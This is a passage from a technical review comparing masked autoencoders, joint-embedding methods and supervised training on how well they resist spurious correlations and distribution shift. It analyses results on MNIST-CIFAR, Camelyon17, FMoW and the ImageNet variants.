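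So far $s$ has been a useful signal by definition. Suppose instead that $s$ is the background, with $s = +1$ for grass and $s = -1$ for sand, and that the label is $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels. The background matches the label in 95% of the training images. The calculations above stay the same because they don't involve labels. The masked representation contains only the background, so a classifier trained on it has 95% accuracy in distribution, 50% on test images that pair animals and backgrounds at random, and 5% if the test set reverses the pairing.

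The result can even be worse than with supervised training. If patch 1 also contains the animal, as a third number $o$ that always equals the label, the background in patch 1 still predicts patch 2 perfectly, so $o$ adds nothing. When the network predicts patch 1 from patch 2, it sees only the background, and its best guess for the animal is $0.9s$. The representation therefore needs only the background in both directions. A supervised classifier trained on the same images would use $o$ and lose no accuracy under the shift.

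Masked prediction favours features that recur across an image. If an animal and its background both extend over two patches, masked prediction keeps both, provided that the representation has room for two features. Objects in ImageNet photographs usually cover many patches, which favours keeping them, but backgrounds usually cover more. Masked prediction would have little reason to keep a lesion that fits inside a single patch.

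Pan and colleagues describe some earlier theory that avoided this problem by assuming that two parts of an image are independent once the label is known. Only the label would then connect the two parts, and masked prediction would isolate it. They object that the parts of a real image share a great deal that the label does not explain, such as the background.

Features that recur across patches need not correspond to objects or scenes. In *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) derived an exact solution for a linear masked autoencoder trained to reconstruct both visible and hidden patches. They conclude that it selects features that are redundant across patches, whereas a plain autoencoder selects features that explain the most variance. When they applied the solution to artificial data in which each value correlates mainly with its neighbours, the encoder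 gave most weight to values at the edges of patches, because these best predict the adjacent patch. Larger patches and higher mask ratios made a linear network trained on small photographs draw on more distant parts of the image. Bisulco and colleagues point out that a linear analysis captures only pairwise correlations, so it may understate what a deep network can extract from the same task.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

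If reconstruction's problem is that it has to account for pixels, a natural remedy is to compare representations instead, as joint-embedding methods do. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when this is better for linear networks. In their model, images consist of useful and irrelevant components, and training adds random noise to each image. The result depends on how well the added noise matches the irrelevant components.

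The variances from the two-patch example make the result concrete. Take one useful component of variance 1, one irrelevant component of variance 100, and a network with a single unit. The alteration adds noise of variance $100\alpha^2$ to the irrelevant component only. With unlimited data, the two methods keep the useful component under these conditions:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{100}{1+\alpha^2} < 1, \ \text{ so } \alpha^2 > 99; \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{1}{1+\alpha^2} < 1, \ \text{ so } \alpha^2 > 0.$$

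Reconstruction needs an enormous alteration, while even a slight alteration of the right kind is enough for joint embedding. If the irrelevant component has variance 0.5, the advantage reverses, because reconstruction keeps the useful component without any alteration and joint embedding still needs one. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and developers know little about good alterations, and joint embedding when irrelevant features are strong, which they think is common in real data.

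Supervised training does better than both in this model. With enough labelled images, it learns to ignore the irrelevant component whatever the alterations, because that component is unrelated to the label. A spurious feature is related to the label, at least in the training data, so the result does not imply that supervised training would ignore features such as grass and sand.

Masking can also do more than the analysis suggests. In the two-patch example, it removed noise of variance 100 without information about which coordinates were noisy, because the noise in one patch did not predict the noise in the other. But the objection still applies to irrelevant variation that affects the whole image, such as fog or a change in brightness, because every visible patch helps to predict that variation in the hidden ones.

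Van Assel and colleagues also used linear probes to compare deep networks on corrupted images. MAE lost an average of 25.1% of its accuracy between the mildest and most severe levels of three corruptions, compared with 10.5% for the joint-embedding method DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. This agrees with their theory, but it is limited evidence about the objectives because BYOL used a different architecture and linear probing tends to disadvantage MAE.

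More recent work examines joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in which a network predicts the representation of a hidden or future part of its input. *VJEPA* (2026) uses a linear test in which irrelevant distractors change slowly, each keeping about 90% of its value from one step to the next. A model that predicts the next frame's pixels has to track the distractors because they are predictable. This is the same background problem, but in time instead of space. In another linear test, *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) reports that even random projections of the data gave better representations than training with a reconstruction loss. It also found, however, that ordinary PCA separated signal from noise very well, and that PCA's second group of four components did better than the JEPA, although nothing in PCA indicated which components were the signal.

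Predicting representations also does not guarantee that the network keeps the right features. *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out that a JEPA's encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target, so the objective does not specify what the representation should contain. In the two-patch example, a network could encode the background in each patch and predict one representation from the other without error.

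## Experiments with planted spurious features

If the input-driven argument is right, a network trained to reproduce its images will keep features that a supervised network drops in favour of a shortcut. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut in the training set. They make an easy feature, such as colour, always or usually match the label, then test on images in which the two are unrelated. The label depends on a harder feature, called the core feature, so a classifier that uses only the easy one fails the test.

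Shi and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training networks from scratch on such images with eight methods. Four were autoencoders: a plain one, a variational autoencoder (VAE, which encodes an image as a probability distribution instead of a single point) and two refinements of the VAE. Three were joint-embedding methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), and the last was supervised learning. The autoencoders reconstructed whole images without masking. The encoder had only a few convolutional layers for the simplest images, and was DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, for medical and satellite images.

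### Separating the features from the classifier

Low accuracy on the shifted images may come from the final classifier instead of the features. To tell these causes apart, Shi and colleagues freeze the network $f$ and train two linear classifiers, or "heads", on its output, $c_i$ with biased (in-distribution) images and $c_o$ with a small set of shifted ones. If $c_o$ classifies shifted images correctly but $c_i$ does not, the network had already encoded the core feature.

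With $\mathrm{acc}_i$ and $\mathrm{acc}_o$ for accuracy on in-distribution and shifted test images, they define the linear head bias $b$ and the shift sensitivity $s$ as

$$b = \mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o) - \mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i), \qquad s = \mathrm{acc}_i(f,c_i) - \mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o).$$

$b$ and $s$ add up to the ordinary drop in accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_i(f,c_i) - \mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i)$. On one test, for example, SimCLR's accuracy was 99.9% in distribution. On shifted images, it was 50.3% with the biased head and 85.8% with the head trained on shifted images. So $b$ is 35.5 points, $s$ is 14.1 points, and most of the 49.6-point drop came from the head.

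Because $s$ compares two different heads, it does not measure the loss any single classifier would have in use. It can be negative if the shifted images are easier for a head trained on some of them.

### What the networks kept

In the MNIST-CIFAR test, each image is a handwritten digit above a small photograph. During training, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane, but the pairing is random in the shifted images. CdSprites contains ovals, hearts and squares, and in its extreme version each shape has its own colour during training.

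Shi and colleagues also planted shortcuts in two WILDS datasets by choosing which images to keep. In their version of Camelyon17, all benign tissue comes from two hospitals and all malignant tissue from a third. In their version of FMoW, each kind of land use comes from a single region, with all wind farms in Asia and all golf courses in the Americas.

The table gives the percent accuracy on the shifted images when the planted correlation is perfect. For the first two tests, this is the accuracy for the harder feature (photograph or shape), and for FMoW it is the accuracy for the worst region. The rows for the biased head are the published accuracies minus $b$.

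| Test | Head trained on | Autoencoders | Joint embedding | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | shifted images | 79.9 | 86.1 | 51.5 |
| | biased images | 50.6 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| CdSprites | shifted images | 52.5 | 82.7 | 44.0 |
| | biased images | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| Camelyon17 | shifted images | 83.1 | 80.9 | 73.4 |
| | biased images | 65.1 | 76.8 | 67.5 |
| FMoW | shifted images | 18.3 | 26.9 | 25.7 |
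| | biased images | 14.9 | 19.7 | 20.4 |

The MNIST-CIFAR experiment gives the clearest support for the input-driven argument. A linear classifier using the supervised network's features identified the photographs at close to the chance rate of 50%, while the autoencoders' features held a good deal of usable information about them. The autoencoders' shift sensitivity was 20.0, compared with 47.6 for supervised learning and 13.7 for joint embedding.

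With the biased head, however, every family of methods scored at chance on both synthetic tests. Label-free training preserved the core feature, but a classifier trained in the usual way on the biased images did not use it. The benefit appeared only with labelled images in which the shortcut did not predict the label.

According to the paper's summary, autoencoders and joint-embedding methods both consistently beat supervised learning under extreme shift. In the paper's table, however, autoencoders scored more than 7 points below supervised learning on FMoW. Autoencoders did best on Camelyon17, but methods within a family differed about as much as the families did. The plain autoencoder reached 75.7% and the VAE 86.0%, while BYOL reached 74.8% and SimCLR 85.8%. In a workshop version of the work, *How Robust Are Pre-Trained Models to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Daunhawer and colleagues (2022)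 concluded only that joint-embedding methods were more robust than both autoencoders and supervised learning, which fits these numbers better.

The strength of the correlation also matters. When colour matched shape imperfectly in the CdSprites training images, the supervised and joint-embedding networks encoded shape so well that the head trained on shifted images made no errors. Supervised learning failed only when the correlation was perfect. The autoencoders stayed at around 50% accuracy whatever the correlation, because they did not encode shape in a form that a linear classifier could use, even without a competing colour cue. This resembles the tangled features that Kaiming He and colleagues describe for MAE, and a more flexible classifier might have done better.

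At a planted correlation of 0.5, the autoencoders led supervised learning on Camelyon17 by 86.3% to 81.5%, but supervised learning led on FMoW by 32.3% to 20.5%. Neither lead depends on a perfect correlation.

### Low sensitivity and low accuracy

Shi and colleagues emphasize shift sensitivity, the drop in accuracy from in-distribution to shifted data, because a low value would mean that in-distribution accuracy reliably predicts accuracy elsewhere. On the unmodified FMoW dataset, sensitivity was 5.0 points for autoencoders, 9.1 for joint-embedding methods and 37.7 for supervised learning. But adding sensitivity to shifted accuracy gives an in-distribution accuracy of only 27.8% for the autoencoders, compared with 73.3% for the supervised network. The supervised network was also more accurate on shifted data, at 35.6% compared with 22.8%.

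The autoencoders lost fewer points than the supervised network partly because they started at only 27.8% accuracy, so they could not have lost the 37.7 points that it did. But they also lost a smaller share of their accuracy, about 18% compared with about 51%. Even so, the supervised network was more accurate on both kinds of image, and by 12.8 points on the shifted ones. Shi and colleagues warn against using autoencoders on complex data and suspect that reconstruction wastes capacity on fine detail, in line with the variance objection.

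Results on unmodified Camelyon17 show a different weakness of shift sensitivity. The autoencoders had a shift sensitivity of −0.2, apparently perfect robustness, but their linear head bias was 31.7. With the ordinary head, their accuracy fell from 86.7% to 55.2%, while the supervised network's fell from 90.3% to 79.4%. The autoencoders were therefore the most robust of the three families by shift sensitivity but the least robust by the usual measure.

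The appropriate measure depends on whether labels are available for the shifted data. For the two WILDS datasets, Shi and colleagues trained the second head on a tenth of the shifted test set. A hospital that can label some of its own slides could do the same. The rows for the biased head are the relevant ones for a developer who cannot do this because they do not know where the classifier will be used.

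### Retraining the last layer of supervised networks

Someone who does have such labels can also use them to repair a supervised network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a procedure called deep feature reweighting, which trains a network on biased, labelled data, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small set in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. The new layer plays the same role as $c_o$.

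One of their tests uses coloured handwritten digits in five classes, each usually with its own colour. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of a small convolutional network without pretraining. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the combination of class and colour where the network does worst.

| Share of training digits in their class's colour | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
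| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

A network trained with no link between colour and class reached 94.5%. Supervised training at a 95% correlation had therefore lost very little information about the digits, even though the finished classifier misclassified most images in its worst group.

The same held for photographs of faces in CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and only 1% of the training images show blond men. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

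Kirichenko and colleagues also tested stacked images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a retrained layer could classify images from the lower half almost as well as a network trained on the lower half alone. They note an exception when the correlation is perfect and the two halves differ greatly in difficulty, as digits and photographs do. Shi and colleagues found their largest advantage for autoencoders over supervised learning in that setting, but even 1% of counterexamples in the training set may be enough to remove most of it.

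As a further control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the digits in the upper half and then fitted a last layer to predict the lower half. It reached 92.1% when the lower half showed clothing and 61.4% when it showed photographs. Features learned for one simple task can therefore happen to carry some information about another. Shi and colleagues included neither such a control nor an untrained network among the eight methods they compared, so it is unclear how much of the autoencoders' 79.9% reflects what they learned from the photographs.

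*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the exception. It studies a two-layer network that has to learn an "exclusive or", a rule that depends on whether two binary inputs differ, while a simpler linear feature also correlates with the label. This linear shortcut competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it, and the paper proves that the shortcut always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. It also points out that last-layer retraining assumes the network has learned both features, which still lacks a theoretical justification.

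Last-layer retraining also has practical limits. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data the method can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely less on texture by retraining its last layer on images with altered textures. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such images.

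Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested last-layer refitting on networks with different kinds of pretraining, which is closer to how developers build classifiers than training from scratch. They pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with labels or with one of three joint-embedding methods, trained it further on biased data, and then refitted the last layer. Supervised pretraining gave the best results across four datasets, with the joint-embedding methods close behind, but the study did not include a generative method.

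Much of the accuracy that last-layer retraining recovers also came from pretraining. On CelebA, a large convolutional network pretrained with labels on ImageNet-22k reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy without training its features on CelebA, while the best network whose features were trained on CelebA reached 92.2%. On FMoW, a smaller network pretrained in the same way reached 50.6% in the worst region. The 35.6% that Shi and colleagues report for supervised learning is therefore a weak baseline, since their network had no pretraining, although the two studies fitted their last layers on different shifted images.

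Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks with higher in-distribution accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, on every dataset except a chest X-ray dataset. On natural images, a pretraining method that improves overall accuracy may therefore also improve the core features, even if the method includes no specific protection against shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in joint-embedding training

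Joint embedding did better than autoencoders on three of the four tests with a perfect planted correlation, but it has shortcuts of its own. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, studied the usual contrastive loss. For an image with embedding $v$, its altered copy $v^+$ and other images $v_j^-$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{v^\top v^+/\tau}}{e^{v^\top v^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{v^\top v_j^-/\tau}}.$$

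The network has to recognize the copy among the other images. A small temperature $\tau$ makes this harder by giving more weight to images that the network represents similarly to the original. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for independent and evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of other images, a network that represents only colour can reach the same minimum loss as one that represents only shape. The loss therefore does not determine which features the network represents.

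They then trained SimCLR on artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. At a high temperature, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly, while a low temperature had the opposite effect. Across 33 encoders, a lower contrastive loss was correlated with fewer errors on colour and more errors on shape and texture. In a second dataset, copies of a digit were placed over photographs of objects. When the training task was too easy, a linear classifier recognized the objects less well using the trained encoder than using the untrained one.

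Shi and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own findings to the linear head, which Robinson and colleagues did not train on shifted data, but this cannot explain the first experiment. In that experiment, all 1,000 combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, so colour did not predict shape and the head had no shortcut to learn. The contrastive encoders themselves had lost part of the information. More plausibly, the outcome depends on the dataset and the settings. On CdSprites, for instance, shape accuracy ranged from 69.2% for SimSiam to 91.1% for BYOL.

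Robinson and colleagues also changed the loss. They lowered the score of the matching pair by $\varepsilon/\tau$ and raised the others by the same amount, so that the features already in use were no longer enough. This improved the encoding of all three features at every temperature they tried, whereas changing the temperature alone improved the encoding of one feature but worsened that of another.

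In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the image alterations. If cropping often removes a small bird but leaves the lake behind it recognizable, altered pictures of different kinds of birds at lakes will look alike more often than altered pictures of one kind of bird in different places. The network then groups images by background. To measure this effect, Hamidieh and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of subgroups apart and counted their errors on altered images. On all four datasets they measured, the alterations obscured the class more often than the spurious feature.

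Hamidieh and colleagues followed the protocol above, training SimSiam from scratch on biased data and fitting the final classifier on balanced data. Balancing the pretraining images as well did not consistently help. Their theory predicts this, because the links come from the alterations as well as the group proportions. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) describes a simpler mechanism. If two attributes nearly always occur together, a network can minimize its loss on those images by learning the easier one and suppressing the other.

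### What carries over to masked autoencoders

None of these experiments plants a label-related shortcut in the training images of a masked autoencoder. The autoencoders of Shi and colleagues are an imperfect substitute because they compressed each MNIST-CIFAR image into 128 numbers, while MAE keeps a separate vector for every visible patch and so has far more room for a second feature. Masking also changes which features are useful, as the two-patch example showed. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit indicates whether the photograph shows a car or a plane but very little about its pixels, so a masked autoencoder would still need to encode the photograph to fill its gaps. A small object in front of a large, uniform background would be a harder test.

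A result on supervised training gives a slight reason for concern about such objects. Izmailov and colleagues found that erasing a random block from each training image reduced worst-group accuracy for birds on misleading backgrounds. They suspect that a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, which would make the background the more reliable cue. However, their network only had to classify the images, not reconstruct the erased blocks. MAE also masks patches scattered across the image, which makes it less likely that a whole object is hidden.

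The corruption experiments by Van Assel and colleagues include MAE, but the features they added were irrelevant to the label rather than correlated with it. Under those conditions, supervised learning did better than self-supervised learning, the reverse of the MNIST-CIFAR result. On small photographs with heavy artificial fog, a supervised network kept the classes much better separated than one trained with VICReg, a joint-embedding method. Adding light fog to the training augmentations improved VICReg's separation.

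*Contrastive Tuning* (2023) reports a shortcut that arose in masked autoencoders without being planted. An encoder trained on reconstruction and a contrastive loss at the same time learned to represent each image's overall colour statistics, which help to match two copies of the same photograph. A linear probe could detect these features from the early layers onwards. The reconstruction objective did not prevent the shortcut, and supervised fine-tuning only partly removed it. Training on reconstruction first and adding the contrastive loss afterwards avoided it.

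## Masked autoencoders on altered versions of ImageNet

Most of the evidence on masked autoencoders (MAEs) comes from ImageNet and its variants, since the planted-shortcut experiments provide little. Researchers fine-tune the pretrained network on ordinary ImageNet, then test it on the altered images with no further training. Kaiming He and colleagues did this with four variants and compared the results with those of vision transformers they had trained from scratch on ImageNet's labels.

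### Against supervised training from scratch

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives the mean corruption error (lower is better). The last row averages the four variants, counting ImageNet-C as 100 minus the error.

| Test set | MAE ViT-B | MAE ViT-L | MAE ViT-H | Supervised ViT-B | Supervised ViT-L | Supervised ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.6 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
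| ImageNet-C (error) | 51.7 | 41.8 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 35.9 | 57.1 | 68.2 | 27.2 | 29.6 | 33.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 48.3 | 59.9 | 64.4 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.5 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.0 |
| Average of the four variants | 41.8 | 55.1 | 62.1 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 45.0 |

At ViT-B, MAE has no overall advantage. It is 8.7 points ahead on ImageNet-A but behind on the other three variants, by 5.9 points on corruptions and 1.1 on each of the other two. It leads by an average of 11 points at ViT-L and 17 at ViT-H. About 60% of the ViT-L lead comes from ImageNet-A and almost none from corruptions, where MAE is clearly ahead only at ViT-H.

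The gap widens because the supervised networks gain little from being larger. From ViT-B to ViT-H, their average rises by 3.4 points, while MAE's rises by 20.3. He and colleagues found the large supervised networks unstable to train and prone to overfitting. They got the best results by using a running average of the weights during training. Without it, supervised accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.1% at ViT-B to 80.9% at ViT-H. MAE may therefore help large networks mainly by reducing overfitting, and if so, better supervised training could provide some of the same benefit.

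Augmentation probably explains little of the difference, because both groups of networks trained on labelled images with the same random distortions and blends, at the same strengths. Training length did differ: the supervised networks went through the labelled images 200 or 300 times, while the MAE networks went through them 50 or 100 times, after 1,600 passes through the same images without labels.

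Fine-tuning details can also improve some scores while worsening others. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the MAE ViT-H on images 448 pixels wide instead of 224, its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 76.7% on ImageNet-A and by 1 to 2 points on renditions and sketches, but its corruption error worsened from 33.8 to 36.8.

In a more recent test, Shrivastava and colleagues report that a fine-tuned MAE stayed above 75% accuracy on many of the ImageNet-C corruptions, including all the weather effects, and declined gradually as severity increased. It did much worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The shifts that MAE handles best are not necessarily those where it beats other kinds of training. In the table above, the MAE ViT-B trails its supervised counterpart by the most on corruptions.

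### Stronger supervised baselines

MAE's apparent robustness depends heavily on the supervised network it is compared with. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 networks, including MAE at two sizes, on ImageNet and seven shifted test sets. These were the four above, ObjectNet, Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-V. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of photographs by style transfer, and ImageNet-V shows three-dimensional objects from viewpoints that an algorithm chose because they confuse classifiers.

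The table gives some of their results. ImageNet-C scores are again 100 minus the error, and the last column is the average over all seven shifted sets. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from vision transformers, and Swin is a transformer that relates patches to one another within local windows. "None" means the network had no separate pretraining and learned only from ImageNet's labels.

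| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet | C | A | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 75.8 | 34.3 | 11.4 | 32.8 | 23.7 | 13.2 | 19.9 |
| ViT-B | MAE | 83.6 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 36.4 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| ViT-B | labels, ImageNet-21K | 84.6 | 57.5 | 44.5 | 56.8 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 38.7 |
| Swin-B | none | 83.4 | 45.6 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 25.5 | 32.0 |
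| ConvNeXt-B | none | 83.8 | 53.2 | 36.6 | 51.3 | 38.2 | 26.3 | 35.3 |
| ViT-L | none | 75.2 | 35.4 | 11.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.2 | 19.8 |
| ViT-L | MAE | 85.1 | 56.2 | 50.6 | 60.0 | 46.4 | 27.3 | 40.9 |
| ViT-L | labels, ImageNet-21K | 85.8 | 65.3 | 56.1 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 30.5 | 46.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.3 | 55.4 | 41.3 | 53.5 | 40.1 | 27.1 | 37.6 |

Compared with the supervised ViT-B, MAE seems to add 14 points under distribution shift. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that self-supervised features contain fewer spurious cues. But their supervised ViT-B reaches only 75.8% on ImageNet, while He and colleagues got 82.3% with the same architecture, images and labels. The better-trained network also scores 12 to 20 points higher on each of the four variants both groups used. Changing the supervised training recipe can therefore make as large a difference as MAE pretraining appears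 to make here.

ConvNeXt-B is a fairer comparison, since its ImageNet accuracy is within 0.2 points of the MAE ViT-B's. It scores higher than MAE on six of the seven shifted sets, by 3.8 points on corruptions and by 1 to 2 points on the others. MAE leads by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A. Swin-B also has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but MAE scores higher than Swin-B on five of the seven sets, including corruptions, renditions and sketches by 3 to 4 points each. The two supervised networks differ from each other more than either differs from the MAE ViT-B, so at this size the choice of architecture matters at least as much as MAE pretraining.

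The ViT-L results are better for MAE. It beats ConvNeXt-L by 0.8 points on ImageNet, 9.3 on ImageNet-A, 6.5 on renditions and 6.3 on sketches. It leads by less than a point on corruptions, ObjectNet and Stylized-ImageNet, and is half a point behind on ImageNet-V. If masked pretraining provides robustness here, it is mostly to drawings and other changes of style, with little sign of robustness to unusual viewpoints or damaged images. Size may also contribute, since ViT-L has about one and a half times as many weights as ConvNeXt-L.

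Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K beats MAE on every test set at both network sizes. Its average lead over the seven shifted sets is about 5 points at each size, and the lead is largest on corruptions. Because ImageNet-21K is about ten times as large as ordinary ImageNet, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the additional data and suggest self-supervised training on larger collections. They also test a Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has the same ImageNet accuracy as the MAE ViT-L (85.1%) and almost the same average under shift (40.5%, against 40.9% for MAE). The MAE network was pretrained on about a tenth as many images but is more than three times as large.

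### Allowing for ImageNet accuracy

The 55-model study makes it possible to estimate how much of MAE's gain under shift is effective robustness. It includes 24 networks that learned from ImageNet's labels alone by standard training, from old convolutional networks to ConvNeXt-L. A straight line fitted to these networks by least squares, on the logit scale of Taori and colleagues, gives

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{renditions}) = 1.26\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{ImageNet}) - 2.07,$$
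$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{sketches}) = 1.34\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{ImageNet}) - 2.72.$$

For example, the first line predicts that a network with 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet will have 49.3% accuracy on renditions. The next table gives each network's effective robustness, in percentage points above or below the lines.

| Network | Measured by | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
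| Supervised ViT-B | He and colleagues | 82.3 | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| MAE ViT-B | He and colleagues | 83.6 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Supervised ViT-L | He and colleagues | 82.6 | +3.8 | +3.0 |
| MAE ViT-L | He and colleagues | 85.9 | +5.0 | +3.0 |
| Supervised ViT-H | He and colleagues | 83.1 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| MAE ViT-H | He and colleagues | 86.9 | +6.8 | +4.5 |
| MAE ViT-B | Liu and colleagues | 83.6 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
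| MAE ViT-L | Liu and colleagues | 85.1 | +7.1 | +6.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 84.3 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K labels | Liu and colleagues | 84.6 | +5.1 | +4.0 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K labels | Liu and colleagues | 85.8 | +9.5 | +9.7 |

At ViT-B, MAE shows no effective robustness. It is close to the lines in one set of measurements. In the other, it is slightly below them and about 4 points behind the matching supervised network on both test sets. At ViT-L, MAE is above the lines, but so is the supervised ViT-L that He and colleagues trained. MAE leads that network by 9.0 points on renditions and 7.8 on sketches before the adjustment, but by only 1.2 and 0.0 points after it. At ViT-H, the adjusted leads are 4.7 and 2.0 points.

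MAE does better in the measurements by Liu and colleagues. Their MAE ViT-L is 6 to 7 points above the lines, about 4.5 points further above them than ConvNeXt-L. This is the best evidence in these data that masked pretraining adds effective robustness at this size. The two groups' results differ because, for nominally the same network, Liu and colleagues report lower ImageNet accuracy than He and colleagues do, but slightly higher accuracy on renditions and sketches.

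These estimates are rough. The large MAE networks are more accurate than any of the 24 baselines, so the lines have to be extended to reach them. The baselines also scatter around the lines. Swin-B, for instance, is 2.3 points below the line for renditions and 3.8 below the one for sketches, so architecture can account for differences of that size. The estimates also depend on which line is used. With the flatter line from *Interpreting CLIP*, which averages over several shifts, MAE ViT-L would have an excess of 3 to 4 points over the supervised ViT-L instead of 0 to 1.

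ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because the baseline there rises by at least eight points for each point gained on ImageNet. In the comparison by He and colleagues, MAE at ViT-L gains 3.3 points on ImageNet and 27.5 on ImageNet-A, or 8.3 points for each ImageNet point. At ViT-H, the ratio is 9.2. The most striking gaps in their robustness table, such as 68.2% against 33.1% at ViT-H, are thus mostly what one would expect from the higher ImageNet accuracy. The two groups' results for MAE ViT-L show the same pattern, differing by 0.8 points on ImageNet and 6.5 on ImageNet-A.

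### Against joint-embedding pretraining

An ideal comparison of MAE with joint-embedding methods would use the same architecture, pretraining images and fine-tuning procedure, but the 55-model study does not allow this. It includes the contrastive method MoCo v3 only as a ResNet-50, which averages 34.2 over all ten test sets, almost the same as the 34.1 for ordinary supervised training.

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) came closer. It fine-tuned publicly available pretrained networks ("backbones") on ImageNet, with an equally large search for good training settings for each. Its ViT-B networks include MAE, DINO and MoCo v3, all pretrained on ordinary ImageNet without labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

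| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 79.2 | 66.5 | 14.9 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| ViT-B | MAE | 83.4 | 73.5 | 36.2 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
| ViT-B | DINO | 83.4 | 72.7 | 35.3 | 49.2 | 36.5 |
| ViT-B | labels, ImageNet-21K | 84.5 | 74.0 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 83.9 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 51.1 | 37.3 |

MAE and DINO have the same ImageNet accuracy to within 0.01 points, so their scores on the altered sets can be compared without adjusting for it. MAE leads by slightly less than a point on both ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, which sampling error alone could explain. On renditions they are practically equal. DINO leads by 1.8 points on sketches, which is too much for sampling error but could still reflect chance differences between training runs. For a fine-tuned ViT-B, then, the choice between generative and joint-embedding pretraining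 seems to make little difference to robustness on these sets.

MoCo v3 is slightly less accurate on ImageNet, at 82.9%, and scores 32.6% on ImageNet-A, again about what that accuracy would predict. Its published scores on renditions and sketches appear to be swapped, since the sketch score is higher, so they are of little use for a close comparison.

The supervised ConvNeXt-B beats MAE on all four variants here. On ImageNet-A it leads by 5.7 points, whereas MAE led by 1.1 points in the 55-model study. The difference comes mostly from ConvNeXt-B, which scores 41.9% here and 36.6% in the 55-model study, so scores for the same named network can vary by 5 points between benchmarks.

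Goldblum and colleagues also ran one test that does not involve fine-tuning on ImageNet. They trained classifiers on computer renderings of objects from 12 classes and tested them on photographs. MAE reached 48.9%, compared with 60.0% for DINO, 57.2% for MoCo v3, 63.6% for a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet's labels and 22.2% for a randomly initialized ViT-B. MAE does not show such a large deficit on the ImageNet variants. One possible reason is that MAE depends more on fine-tuning to make its features usable, which is a disadvantage when the fine-tuning images are artificial. But each network trained for only ten passes at one fixed learning rate, and Goldblum and colleagues do not report accuracy on held-out renderings. MAE may therefore have learned the task less well, rather than being more sensitive to the shift from renderings to photographs.

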